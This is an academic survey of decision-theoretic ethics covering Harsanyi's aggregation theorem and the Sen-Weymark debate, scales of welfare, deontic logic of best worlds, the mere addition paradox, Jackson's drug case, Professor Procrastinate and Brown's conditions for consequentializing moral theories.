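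Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not need the hypothesis, because they built utilities out of a ranking of prospects. Arrow saw in 1951 that their theorem does not support it either. If we square all of a person's utilities, we can describe her as maximizing the expected square root of the new numbers. Utilities of 0, ½ and 1 for Neither, Keep and Help become 0, ¼ and 1. An even chance of Help or Neither still ties with Keep, because both have an expected square root of ½. The original numbers give a simpler description, but Arrow thought this convenience had "nothing to do with welfare considerations". He warned that thinking otherwise would let people's tastes for gambling govern the distribution of income.

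Broome's argument for the hypothesis starts with the question of what it means for one amount of good to be greater than another. A plausible answer is that it counts for more when we weigh the two against each other, and gambles are one place where we do this. Suppose x is better for Ann than y, and y is better for her than z. If she takes an even chance of x or z instead of y for certain, she may gain the difference between x and y or lose the difference between y and z. If the gamble is worse for her than y, the possible loss counts for more than the possible gain, and we might infer that it is the larger amount of good. Her utilities match this inference, because

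u(y) > ½u(x) + ½u(z) implies u(y) − u(z) > u(x) − u(y).

Broome concedes that the argument is weak on its own. The gamble may be worse because risk is bad in itself, not because Ann has more to lose than to gain. But he thinks Harsanyi's theorem, on which overall good is a sum of people's utilities, makes the argument much stronger. Differences in utility then determine how Ann's possible gains weigh against her own possible losses, and how her gains weigh against Ben's losses. It is natural to think that something with both roles is an amount of good. A critic can still hold that caution about risk and concern for the worse off happen to require the same curve. This would be a surprising coincidence, since fairness matters when we weigh one person's interests against another's but not when Ann gambles with her own.

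Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest a further argument. Given Harsanyi's premises and anonymity, the correct attitude to risks to welfare must be the same for everybody. There are many degrees of caution and of boldness but only one neutral attitude, so neutrality seems special. This is a reason to favor neutrality over any particular degree of caution, but less clearly a reason to think that no degree of caution is correct.

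### Sen and Weymark's objection

Harsanyi relied on neither of these arguments. He wrote that the main task of a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function is to indicate how important a person's goals are to her. Broome thinks Harsanyi based this on what he supposed the word "utility" meant, although the theory defines utility only as a number that represents preferences.

Sen objected that Harsanyi had not connected the numbers in his theorem with welfare. The theorem is consistent with both the total rule and the root-sum rule, but only the total rule is utilitarian in the traditional sense. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2016) reports that Sen therefore regarded the theorem as "primarily a representation theorem", meaning a proof that we can write a ranking in a certain numerical form.

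Sen calls the theorem's numbers "V-values". He accepts that the V-value of a social outcome is a linear combination of individual V-values, but sees no obligation to use V-values whenever we talk about welfare. Harsanyi never seems to have seen this point. He replied that Sen would have us choose policies exactly as utilitarians do while disguising the fact, which he called a "camouflage operation". Greaves (2017) quotes the exchange at length in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*.

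The objection became better known after Weymark surveyed the dispute in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). According to Fleurbaey and Mongin, economists who rejected utilitarianism anyway tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it further, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it.

In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark traces the objection to the claim that von Neumann-Morgenstern theory is ordinal, whereas Harsanyi's conclusion requires cardinal utility. The functions whose expected values represent a ranking differ only in their zero and unit, so utility seems cardinal if we represent rankings by expected values. We need a reason to represent them that way, because any increasing transformation of expected utility, such as its cube, puts prospects in the same order. Weymark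 concedes that a reply by Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he argues that the reply is inadequate as a normative defense.

Harsanyi's conclusion may still be true, but he needs Bernoulli's hypothesis as an extra premise. Anyone who accepts that hypothesis together with Harsanyi's other premises and anonymity must give up priority for the worse off. Broome therefore criticizes Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, who measured wellbeing by von Neumann-Morgenstern utility in a 2009 paper against prioritarianism. He thinks that whether to measure wellbeing this way is central to whether prioritarianism is credible.

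### Is there any other scale?

Someone who rejects Bernoulli's hypothesis needs another account of what amounts of welfare are. Greaves doubts that the word "well-being" ever had a precise enough meaning to supply one. She compares it with "big". Everyone can tell which of two cubic packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves suggests that utilitarians before the 1940s used "well-being" just as imprecisely, in that they could say which lives were better for people and spoke of larger and smaller gains, but had not settled on a scale.

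If so, Harsanyi had no other determinate quantity to confuse with utility. We can interpret him as choosing one of several permissible meanings and then asking whether utilitarianism, in that sense, is true. Greaves compares this with what happened to "mass" after Einstein. Special relativity distinguishes an object's rest mass from its relativistic mass, which depends on its speed. Newton's followers had used "mass" without making this distinction, so textbook writers had to choose a meaning, and they did not change the subject by doing so.

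Greaves considers two views about meaning that might explain the dispute, and rejects both. An *operationalist* thinks that a concept has content only if there is a procedure for measuring it, and so might accept only utilities revealed by choices under risk. Greaves objects that physicists cannot define "mass" by measurement without using other theoretical terms such as "force". A *primitivist*, as Greaves describes Sen, thinks that a concept needs no definition if we have intuitive access to when it applies. She replies that insisting there must be a fact about whether the Prime Minister's house is "blorg", an invented word, does not give the question a meaning.

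There are other proposals for measuring amounts of welfare. Greaves discusses some of them, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list six:

| Scale | What measures a difference in welfare | What the scale assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of people | How many people's gains would match it | Overall good is the sum of welfare |
| Years of life | How many years in one state match a year in another | Lifetime welfare is a sum over time |
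| Kinds of good | How much pleasure would make up for it | Each kind of good contributes independently |
| Noticeable steps | How many just-noticeable increases in pleasure it contains | Welfare is pleasure, and all such steps are equal |
| Physiology | A difference in hormone levels or neuron firing rates | Welfare is pleasure, and equal physical changes always matter equally |
| Ranked changes | A direct comparison of one exchange with another | We can rank exchanges as well as outcomes |

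Harsanyi's opponents cannot use numbers of people as the scale, because doing so would assume the conclusion they dispute. Greaves objects that scales based on counting distinguishable states or measuring the brain are not guaranteed to track importance. For example, there might be many more distinguishable states between two similar levels of great happiness than between misery and contentment. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities come from judgments about which prospects are better, so they have at least some connection with how much a difference matters.

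Ranked changes are a bigger problem for her view. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this scale the most general of the six because it places no substantive constraints on comparisons of welfare. Applied to worlds, it would let someone judge that moving from Keep to Help is twice as great an improvement as moving from Neither to Keep. Keep then has a value of ⅓, whatever that person thinks about gambles.

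But one natural interpretation of these judgments relies on gambles again. Suppose a fair coin will produce Neither on heads and Keep on tails, and an agent can improve only one of these results before the toss. If she replaces Neither with Keep on heads, she gets Keep for certain. If she replaces Keep with Help on tails, she gets an even chance of Help or Neither. Suppose also that the greater improvement is defined as the one that produces the better prospect here. Then an agent who ranks Keep and that even chance as equally good must regard the two improvements as equal, as Bernoulli's hypothesis implies. She can reject the definition and say that improving tails is the greater improvement but exposes her to a worse risk. That position is coherent, but she then needs another way to tell which improvement is greater. If she says she can see it directly, she faces Greaves's doubts about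 primitivism.

Greaves's defense counts more views as utilitarian, which makes the label less informative. Suppose one person ranks prospects by expected total welfare and another by the expected sum of the square roots of welfare, and each applies the same rule to prospects for a single individual. If amounts of welfare are whatever von Neumann-Morgenstern utility measures, both people are utilitarians. They still disagree about whether the agent should set out for Ben and Cy when her chance of reaching them in time is 40 percent. Greaves would probably not mind, since she calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup".

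Mongin and Fleurbaey have tried to answer Sen by adding an independent measure of welfare to the formal model, and axioms that make it agree with utility. Greaves replies that the symbol for this measure is just more uninterpreted mathematics unless somebody can say which quantity it stands for. Her reply succeeds only if none of the other scales gives the symbol a meaning.

### Real quantities or convenient descriptions?

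A similar problem arises for probabilities. Theorems such as Savage's show that we can represent a person with suitable preferences as having degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that we can also represent her as having degrees of belief that break those laws, unless we assume the expected utility framework. Using Arrow's trick, we can replace each probability p with p² and suppose that she weights utilities by the square root of her degree of belief. Her preferences stay the same, but her degrees of belief that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails are now ¼ each, while her degree of belief that it will land one way or the other is still 1.

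A realist about degrees of belief thinks that they are real features of a person's mind and not just a convenient way to summarize her preferences. In *Realism and representations in decision theory*, a draft, Edward Elliott asks when two representations of a person's preferences are different psychological theories and when they are only different notations for the same one. We can ask the same about goodness. For Sen, "Keep is halfway up, and risk is neutral" and "Keep is a third of the way up, and risk is bad" are different moral views, but for Greaves they differ only in wording until someone says what "how far up" means. It may be harder to be a realist about amounts of goodness, because we can at least look for degrees of belief in a person's mind.

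*Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg 2011) argues that representation theorems can neither establish what utilities are nor justify the rule of maximizing expected utility. Such a theorem shows that someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms ranks prospects *as if* she maximized an expected value. It doesn't follow that there is some quantity whose expected value she ought to maximize.

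*Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) reverses the usual order by starting with probabilities and utilities and using them to work out which preferences are rational. Its most basic requirement is *dominance*, the principle that an act is better if it does better however things turn out. The resulting theory agrees with expected utility theory and also covers some cases in which expected utilities are infinite or undefined. It suits people who think we can justify the laws of probability without appealing to preferences, for example because beliefs that obey those laws are more accurate.

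Dominance alone cannot rank Keep against an attempt to help Ben and Cy, because the attempt turns out better if the agent arrives in time and worse if she does not. A theory of this kind therefore also needs a principle for trading gains in one state against losses in another. Suppose we measure value by total welfare and hold that moving value from one state to an equally likely one makes an option no better or worse. If there are three equally likely states and the agent arrives in time only in the first, setting out gives values of (33, 9, 9). Moving 8 from the first state to the second gives (25, 17, 9), and then moving 8 from the first to the third gives (17, 17, 17), which is what Keep gives for certain. So an attempt with a one-third chance of achieving Help is exactly as good as Keep.

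Neutrality about risk enters this derivation through the assumption that moving value between states makes no difference. A cautious person will deny this, because (17, 17, 17) involves no risk and (33, 9, 9) does. Easwaran acknowledges that his theory requires assumptions about as strong as those of the classical theory. The advantage of his theory for ethics is that a theorist who starts with amounts of value cannot mistake the shape of a utility function for evidence about those amounts.

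### Ethics without numbers

In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2024) asks how much of this theory can do without numerical scales, and develops a qualitative version of Sen's framework that uses welfare levels themselves instead of the numbers that represent them. When we multiplied all of Ann's numbers by 10, we could have been changing the unit on her scale or describing a case in which she is ten times as well off. The numbers are the same in both cases, but her welfare changes only in the second.

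Nebel applies the framework to derivations of utilitarianism and to the question whether prioritarianism is meaningful. Some prioritarian formulas depend on the choice of unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention 1 − e^(−w) as an alternative to the square root that also works for negative welfare. If we add up these values for two people, (1, 1) scores 1.26 and (0, 3) scores 0.95. If we make the unit of welfare ten times as large, the same outcomes become (0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0.3), and the second now scores higher, by 0.26 to 0.19. A prioritarian who uses this formula must therefore say which amount of welfare counts as 1. The root-sum ranking stays the same whatever the unit, because a change of unit multiplies every square root by the same factor.

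We can state Bernoulli's hypothesis without assigning numbers to welfare. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, an even chance of x or y is as good for someone as an even chance of z or w if and only if the improvement from z to x is as great as the improvement from y to w. For worlds, this means Keep is as good as an even chance of Help or Neither exactly when the improvement from Neither to Keep is as great as the improvement from Keep to Help. A cautious person can also deny this without using numbers, but she still has to explain what makes one improvement greater than another.

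## How does a ranking of worlds tell an agent what to do?

If an agent knows which world each of her actions would bring about, she needs only a ranking of those worlds and a rule for choosing an action based on it. She does not need to know how much better one world is than another. The obvious rule is to choose the best available world, but there may be several best worlds or none.

### Best, unbeaten or good enough

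A world is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other available world, and *maximal* if no available world is better. Every optimal world is maximal, and in a complete ranking every maximal world is optimal too. If Keep and Help tie at the top, both are optimal, so the agent may choose either, and her only duty is to avoid Neither.

When the ranking has gaps, a world can be maximal without being optimal. The cautious person from the first section ranks Keep and Help above Neither but doesn't rank them against each other, so no world is optimal. If only an optimal choice could be right, everything she could do would be wrong. But Keep and Help are both maximal, so a rule that requires only a maximal world allows either of them and excludes Neither. Any finite set of worlds has a maximal member, provided that "better than" never forms a cycle.

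This rule still treats a gap in the ranking differently from a tie. Suppose we replace Help with the slightly better Help⁺. If Keep and Help were tied, the agent must now choose Help⁺, but if they were unranked, she may still choose Keep.

Michael Slote suggested a more lenient rule, on which an act need only be good enough. Eggleston (2017), in *Decision Theory*, traces it to the economist Herbert Simon's idea of *satisficing*. The ranking does not determine what is good enough, so we have to pick a benchmark. If we rank by total welfare and Keep is the benchmark, the agent may choose Keep or Help. Tied worlds always fall on the same side of the benchmark, but gaps in the ranking cause difficulty. The cautious person cannot say whether Help reaches a benchmark set at Keep, so she must decide whether "good enough" means at least as good as the benchmark or merely not worse than it. Another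 worry is that the rule lets the agent choose Help over Help⁺ even if Help⁺ would make nobody worse off.

### Duties that arise after a breach

Logicians have built the idea of choosing the best into the meaning of "ought". In a tradition that goes back to Bengt Hansson (1969) and David Lewis (1973), A ought to be the case given B if and only if A is true in all the best worlds where B is true. A is permissible given B if and only if "not A" is not obligatory given B. When there are best worlds where B is true, this means that A is true in at least one of them.

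An older approach, standard deontic logic, divides worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and counts as obligatory whatever is true in all the acceptable ones. It has trouble with duties that arise only when someone violates another duty. Suppose the agent ought to go and help Ann as she promised. If she is not coming, she ought to phone and say so, but if she is coming, a call would only worry Ann. From best to worst, the worlds are:

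1. She goes and does not phone.
2. She goes and phones.
3. She stays at home and phones.
4. She stays at home and does not phone.

If every world in which she breaks her promise is unacceptable, the division cannot distinguish world 3 from world 4, but a ranking can. World 1 is the best world, so she ought to go and ought not to phone. World 3 is the best world in which she stays at home, so given that she stays at home, she ought to phone. Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent (2022), in *Dyadic obligations*, report that Hansson, Lewis and others also concluded that such duties call for an ordering of worlds by how good they are.

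A new condition can therefore reverse a duty. Her staying at home does not imply that she has an unconditional duty to phone, since the best world is still one in which she goes. But once the last bus has left and she can no longer go, only worlds 3 and 4 remain open to her, and phoning becomes an unconditional duty.

### When there are only better and better worlds

Suppose the agent can raise Ann's welfare to any level below 10 but not to 10 itself, and nothing else matters. For every world the agent can choose, a better one is available, so there are no best worlds. Every statement is then true in "all the best worlds", because there are none in which it could be false. It follows that the agent ought to help Ann, ought not to help her, and ought to do everything else as well. To avoid this, many logicians make the *limit assumption*, which in its simplest form is that if there are any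 B-worlds, there are best B-worlds.

Lewis rejected the limit assumption and changed the rule. On his version, A ought to be the case given B if there is a world where both are true, and A is true in every B-world at least as good as that one. (If there are no B-worlds, everything is obligatory given B.) In the example, the agent ought to raise Ann's welfare to at least 9, because it is at least 9 in some world and in every world at least as good as that one. By the same reasoning, she ought to raise it to at least 9.9, at least 9.99 and so on. She has no duty to leave Ann alone, so the absurd result disappears. But she cannot do everything she ought to do, because any level she picks falls short of infinitely many of these targets. A satisficer, who might treat 9 as good enough, avoids the problem.

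Gaps affect these rules differently. The table shows what the agent ought to do in the promise case when Keep and Help both rank above Neither.

| Rule | Keep and Help tie | Keep and Help are unranked |
|---|---|---|
| True in all optimal worlds | Help somebody | Everything is obligatory |
| True in all maximal worlds | Help somebody | Help somebody |
| Lewis's rule | Help somebody | She ought to keep her promise and ought to break it |

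Lewis's rule produces a conflict in the last case because no other world is at least as good as Keep, and none is at least as good as Help, so the rule derives a separate duty from each. His rule suits complete rankings, while maximality suits incomplete rankings that contain a world that no other world is better than.

### Checking the logic by computer

*Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2023) encodes all three rules in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking proofs. Its tool Sledgehammer searches for proofs, and Nitpick searches for counterexamples. For the rules based on optimal or maximal worlds, for instance, the limit assumption guarantees that no possible situation creates conflicting duties. Without the assumption, Nitpick found a counterexample with three worlds.

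Another principle they tested is that acting on a permission doesn't change one's other duties. If B is permissible and C is obligatory, C should still be obligatory given B. This holds for any transitive ranking if "best" means optimal, but if it means maximal, the ranking must also be complete. The cautious person in Hammond's decision trees shows why completeness is needed. She ought to avoid Help when Help⁺ is available, and she may pass up Help⁺ for Keep. But given that she passes up Help⁺, no remaining option is better than Help, so Help becomes permissible.

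The programs confirmed only that a property of the ranking guarantees a principle. Nitpick found models in which the principle holds but the property does not. Computer proofs also do not settle whether "true in all the best worlds" is a good account of obligation.

### Parfit's mere addition paradox

Parent and Benzmüller also applied their program to a puzzle from Derek Parfit about three populations. In A, everyone has an excellent life. A⁺ adds some people whose lives are less good but worth living. B has as many people as A⁺, all equally well off, at a level slightly above the average in A⁺ but below the level in A. Three judgments seem plausible:

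- A⁺ is at least as good as A, because adding lives worth living does not make things worse.
- B is better than A⁺, because it has a higher average and no inequality.
- A is better than B.

If "at least as good as" is transitive, the first two judgments imply that B is better than A, which contradicts the third. Someone who accepts the first two and repeats the reasoning will reach the Repugnant Conclusion. Larry Temkin and others have suggested giving up transitivity.

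Parent and Benzmüller show that we need not give up all of it. They treat the populations as propositions, each of which may be true in many worlds, and say that X is at least as good as Y if X is permissible given that X or Y is true. All three judgments are then consistent under each of the three rules for obligation if the ranking of worlds is merely *acyclic*, meaning that "better than" never forms a cycle. In a simple example with one world for each population, A is better than B, B is better than A⁺, and A ties with A⁺.

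An agent can use this ranking, but the results are odd. If all three worlds are available, only A is maximal, and so permissible. If B is not available, A⁺ is permissible too. So whether she may create the extra people depends on whether she could have made everyone equal instead. If each world has its own degree of goodness, as Broome's argument for transitivity assumes, B cannot be both worse than A and better than A⁺ if A and A⁺ are equally good. The program shows that the position is consistent, but not that it is right.

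*Quasi-transitivity* is a stronger condition, on which "better than" must be transitive but "equally good" need not be. It allows all three judgments if best worlds are optimal ones, or if we use Lewis's rule. If best worlds are maximal ones, it allows them only when there are infinitely many worlds, for the following reason:

1. Since A⁺ is at least as good as A, some A⁺-world is such that no A-world or A⁺-world beats it. Call it w₁.
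2. Since B is better than A⁺, w₁ is not maximal among the A⁺-worlds and B-worlds. So some world w₂ beats it, and by step 1 w₂ must be a B-world.
3. Since A is better than B, some A-world or B-world w₃ beats w₂. By quasi-transitivity w₃ also beats w₁, so by step 1 it is not an A-world. It must be another B-world.
4. The same reasoning gives a w₄ that beats w₃, and so on. No world can appear twice, because it would then be better than itself.

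In their summary, Parent and Benzmüller write that quasi-transitivity works whichever rule we choose, but this proof rules it out under maximality when there are finitely many worlds. Full transitivity is likewise consistent with the judgments under maximality only if there are infinitely many worlds. They find it questionable to assume infinitely many worlds for this purpose, because the solution relies on endless chains of better worlds, and such chains made everything obligatory in the example about Ann's welfare.

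### Jackson's drug case

The rules so far do not depend on how likely the worlds are. Frank Jackson showed in 1991 why likelihood matters, with an example that Feldman retells. Dr. Jill must choose one of three treatments for her patient John. Drug A is sure to help him but will not cure him completely. One of drugs B and C would cure him and the other would be disastrous, but Jill has no idea which is which. The following values are only illustrative.

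| | B is the cure | C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Give B | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| Give C | −100 | 10 | −45 |

Jill should clearly give John drug A, even though she knows that A does not have the best outcome. In the best worlds, she gives John whichever of B and C is the cure, so on the "best worlds" account of obligation, she ought not to give him A. The logic also supports a tempting argument for the same conclusion. If B is the cure, she ought not to give A, and if C is the cure, she ought not to give A, so she ought not to give A.

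The order of the outcomes does not explain why A is the right choice. If the wrong drug had a value of 5 instead of −100, the order would be the same, but B and C would each have an expected value of 7.5, and Jill should give one of them instead of A. With the original values, B has a higher expected value than A only if Jill is more than about 96 percent sure that B is the cure.

### Objective and subjective rightness

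According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), an agent's *objective* obligations depend on all the morally relevant facts, including those she does not know. Her *subjective* obligations depend on what she believes, or on what her evidence supports. Jill's objective obligation is to give John the cure, whichever drug that is, but her subjective obligation is to give him drug A.

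Philosophers disagree about which of these determines whether an act is right. The first section's definition of consequentialism is objective, and Hájek (2024) presents a similar one as standard in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*. J. J. C. Smart also held that rightness depends on actual results, but thought that an act with the greatest expected value is rational. On this view, when Jill gives A, she acts rationally but not rightly.

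Jackson makes rightness itself depend on expected value. His reason, quoted in Heydari Fard's *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* (2018), is that a guide to action "must in some appropriate sense be present to the agent's mind". On his account, the ranking of outcomes supplies the values and the agent's own beliefs supply the probabilities. The agent need not be trying to maximize anything. Jackson thinks it would be "double counting" to treat maximizing expected value as a further good alongside the outcomes.

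McCarthy's worry about absurd beliefs applies here too. If Jill is 99 percent sure, for no good reason, that B is the cure, then on Jackson's account she ought to give B.

Objective theories have the opposite problem. *Ethical Choice under Uncertainty*, an informal forum post, objects that they make it wrong to rescue a drowning child who goes on to become Hitler. A defender can reply that the rescuer acts wrongly but deserves no blame. That reply separates two questions we might ask afterwards, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to rescue the child.

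A subjective theory can also give Jill a reason to find out which drug is the cure, because seeking more information is itself one of her options, according to the post. If a harmless test would identify the cure, testing first and then giving the right drug has an expected value of 10, compared with 6 for giving A at once.

*A Consequentialist Distinction between What We Ought to Do and Ought to Try* (2008) separates the two in another way, holding that we ought to do what has the best actual outcome but ought to try to do what has the greatest expected value. In the drug case, Jill should then try to do something she knows is not what she ought to do. This is consistent, but anyone who wants a single answer about what to do will still choose by expected value.

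### Professor Procrastinate

An agent may know all the facts and still have to decide which worlds count as available. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before an important job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never writes the comments, the student will get no offer. Procrastinate can write them, but if she agreed, she would freely put it off and never write them. Holly Smith, then writing as Holly Goldman, published the original version of the case in 1978, and *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986) contains a well-known variation.

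Nobody disputes how the three outcomes rank. *Possibilists* hold that Procrastinate ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action she could follow, even though she would not go on to write the comments. *Actualists* hold that she ought to decline, because if she agreed she would not write the comments, and that outcome is worse than what would happen if she declined.

Feldman is a possibilist, and his 1986 definition is in effect Lewis's rule restricted to accessible worlds, those the agent can still bring about. Something ought to happen if it happens in some accessible world and in every accessible world at least as good as that one. Procrastinate can bring about the world in which she agrees and writes the comments, and that world is better than any other accessible world, so she ought to agree.

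But if she acts on this obligation, she will bring about the worst outcome. This seems especially hard to accept when the stakes are higher, such as if the student would die unless somebody else wrote the comments. Possibilists reply that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to agree, but also a conditional obligation to decline, given that she will not write the comments. The conditional obligation has the same structure as the agent's duty to phone Ann if she is staying at home.

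Critics also argue that a friend who knows Procrastinate will not write the comments should tell her to decline. Feldman answers that good advice can be false. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left. But this analogy is weaker than it looks, because the advice to Procrastinate works only if she follows it.

Possibilists object that actualism lets people avoid duties by having bad characters. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today, but nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today. He is able to refrain on both days, yet actualists must say that he ought to kill one person today.

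Jackson and Pargetter's version of actualism softens this result by making obligations relative to a set of options. Procrastinate ought to decline if we compare only what she can do now, but she ought to agree and write the comments if we compare whole courses of action. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), a blog post, quotes a passage in which they separate how to evaluate options from how to select the set of options, and say that the right set depends on which question we want to answer. They must therefore deny that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

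Jackson and Pargetter accept that a moral theory must not make it impossible for someone to do everything she ought. They argue that Procrastinate's two obligations meet this requirement, even though she cannot both decline and agree. Another blog post, *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), quotes their argument. She is obliged to decline only because she would not write the comments if she agreed. If she did agree and write them, she would have had no obligation to decline. The argument is sound, but it does not tell her which of the two obligations to act on today.

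Making obligations relative to sets of options has another drawback. Suppose a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, listed from best to worst. If he did not gamble, he would kill someone. Relative to the options of gambling and not gambling, he ought to gamble, even though he could go to work instead.

According to *securitism*, a view between these two, what an agent ought to do depends on which courses of action she can secure by what she intends now. If deciding today to write the comments would lead Procrastinate to write them, she ought to agree. If no decision she could make today would have this effect, she ought to decline. This seems right, since she is then responsible for failures she can prevent now but does not have to rely on a future self she cannot control. But if no decision the murderer could make today, except to kill one person now, would stop him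 from killing ten tomorrow, securitists too must say that he ought to kill that one person, even though he will be able to refrain tomorrow.

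## Can every moral theory be written as a ranking of worlds?

The rules in the last section derive verdicts about acts from a ranking of worlds. One can also start from a moral theory's verdicts and look for a ranking that yields them, which philosophers call *consequentializing* the theory. This succeeds if, under some ranking, the acts the theory permits in every choice are exactly those with the best available outcomes.

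The usual method is James Dreier's recipe, described in the first section, which treats whatever a theory counts against an act as a bad feature of the outcome. Douglas Portmore gave a similar recipe in 2007. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a more mechanical version, which ranks the outcome of every permissible act above the outcome of every available impermissible one. Suppose a theory holds that people must obey the Ten Commandments because God wills it. Its consequentialist counterpart ranks worlds in which the agent obeys above worlds in which she does not, so it forbids the same acts without referring to God.

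Philosophers try to write moral theories as rankings of worlds for different reasons. Portmore and others find consequentialism compelling but cannot accept some implications of classical utilitarianism, for example that one may kill an innocent person to produce slightly more pleasure overall. They hope a better ranking will avoid these implications. Dreier wants to show that the distinction between consequentialist and other theories is unimportant, because every plausible theory can take either form. Seth Lazar wants to apply decision theory to duties and rights. Portmore can tolerate a few mismatched verdicts if the resulting theory is more plausible overall, but Dreier and Lazar need every verdict to match.

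### One broken promise to prevent two others

Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking his own.

| World | Abe's promise | Bert's promise | Carl's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe keeps his word | kept | broken | broken |
| Abe breaks his word | broken | kept | kept |

Many people think Abe should keep his word even if doing so leads to two broken promises instead of one. A ranking that treats a broken promise as a bad feature of the outcome does not give this result, because it ranks two broken promises as worse than one, other things being equal. Giving promises lexical priority does not help either, since it only stops welfare from outweighing them.

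Ranking the upper world higher for everyone also fails. Suppose Bert had to choose between the same two worlds. If people must keep their own promises even when others will then break more, Bert should choose the lower world, where he keeps his. Abe and Bert should then make opposite choices, so no single ranking can match both.

Amartya Sen's solution is to let the ranking depend on who evaluates the worlds. Abe ranks the upper world higher and Bert ranks the lower one higher, while a bystander may simply count broken promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reason for this that is independent of the desired verdict. People have a special responsibility for their own conduct, so Abe should blame himself more for breaking his promise than for letting two others break theirs.

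Brown doubts that Sen's approach leaves a single thing that everyone ought to maximize. He considers an analogy with a race, in which both runners aim to win but a different result would count as success for each. To make this precise, we can rank pairs of a world and a person. The upper world paired with Abe ranks above the lower world paired with Abe, and the order is reversed for Bert. But nobody chooses between a pair containing Abe and a pair containing Bert. We can therefore change how such pairs compare without changing what either man may do, so many rankings fit the same verdicts, while Brown's definition requires exactly one. A defender of Sen could reply that the ranking should not compare pairs with different people, which removes the surplus rankings but makes the ranking incomplete.

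Nathan Robert Howard argues that the ranking need not be relative to agents, because the outcomes can be. On his 2022 proposal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, we can distinguish outcomes partly by how they are presented. "I break my promise" and "Abe breaks his promise" might then be different outcomes for Abe, even though they describe the same event. This allows Howard to keep the claim that one may always bring about the best outcome, but his outcomes are no longer just possible worlds.

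Kieran Setiya and Tom Dougherty also avoid relative rankings. One neutral strategy is to treat breaking a promise in order to prevent other breaches as an especially bad kind of act. Everyone could then rank the upper world higher, because the lower one contains such an act. But the difficulty returns if Abe can prevent two other people from each committing such an act only by committing one himself.

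### Brown's three conditions

Brown proves that some theories cannot be consequentialized. He represents a theory by a function R. If an agent *i* can choose any world in a finite, non-empty set A, then Rᵢ(A) contains the worlds she may permissibly choose. A theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete preorder for which Rᵢ(A) always consists of the best worlds in A, whoever the agent is. This holds if and only if the theory satisfies three conditions:

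- *Agent neutrality*: Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A) for all agents *i* and *j*, so people with the same options may do the same things.
- *No moral dilemmas*: Rᵢ(A) is never empty.
- *Dominance*: if x is right and y is wrong in one of an agent's choices, then y is wrong in all her choices in which x is available.

A consequentialist theory satisfies these conditions. Its ranking is the same for everyone, and every finite set has a best world. If x is right and y is wrong in one set of options, x is better than y, so y is not best in any set that includes x.

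For the converse, suppose a theory satisfies the conditions. Because the theory is agent-neutral, we can ignore who is choosing. Define x ≽ y to mean that x is right when x and y are the only options.

1. *The ranking is complete.* Because there are no dilemmas, at least one of x and y is right in a choice between them.
2. *The ranking is transitive.* Suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z, but not x ≽ z. Then z is right and x is wrong in a choice between those two, so by dominance x is wrong when all three are available. If y were right among the three, dominance would make x wrong in a choice between x and y, contrary to x ≽ y. If z were right and y wrong, dominance would make y wrong in a choice between y and z, contrary to y ≽ z. So all three are wrong, which is a dilemma.
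3. *The best worlds are the right ones.* Suppose x is right in A. If x were wrong in a choice between x and some other member y, then y would be right there, and dominance would make x wrong in A. So x is at least as good as every member of A. Now suppose x is wrong in A. Some y in A is right, so by dominance x is wrong in a choice between x and y, and x is not best.
4. *No other ranking works.* Any two different rankings disagree about some pair of worlds, and so about the choice between them.

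The duty to keep one's own promises violates agent neutrality, as the example of Abe and Bert showed. Robert Nozick's view of rights also violates it. He held that rights are side constraints, which an agent must not violate even to prevent more violations by others. He contrasted this view with a "utilitarianism of rights", which minimizes the total number of violations and can be consequentialized. Brown concedes that his argument here relies on assuming that any agent could face any set of worlds. If we considered only choices that people could really face, Abe's options might never be the same as Bert's, and then agent neutrality would rule nothing out.

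Absolute prohibitions can create moral dilemmas. Suppose breaking a promise is always wrong, and an agent has promised to be with Ann at noon and with Ben in another town at the same time. Whatever she does is wrong. Peterson (2008), in *The Asymmetry Argument*, would accommodate such dilemmas with an incomplete or cyclic ranking, in which no available world is at least as good as all the others.

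Brown objects that an incomplete ranking does not make every option wrong. Suppose he promises to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral. You later learn that no sight is more impressive than the cathedral, but that it is incomparable with Stonehenge and so not at least as impressive. Brown thinks you have no grounds for complaint. Likewise, a world is one of the best if no available world is better, so consequentialists must permit the agent to choose it. This reply does not affect cyclic rankings, but those are not transitive. Dreier denies that theories containing dilemmas are plausible.

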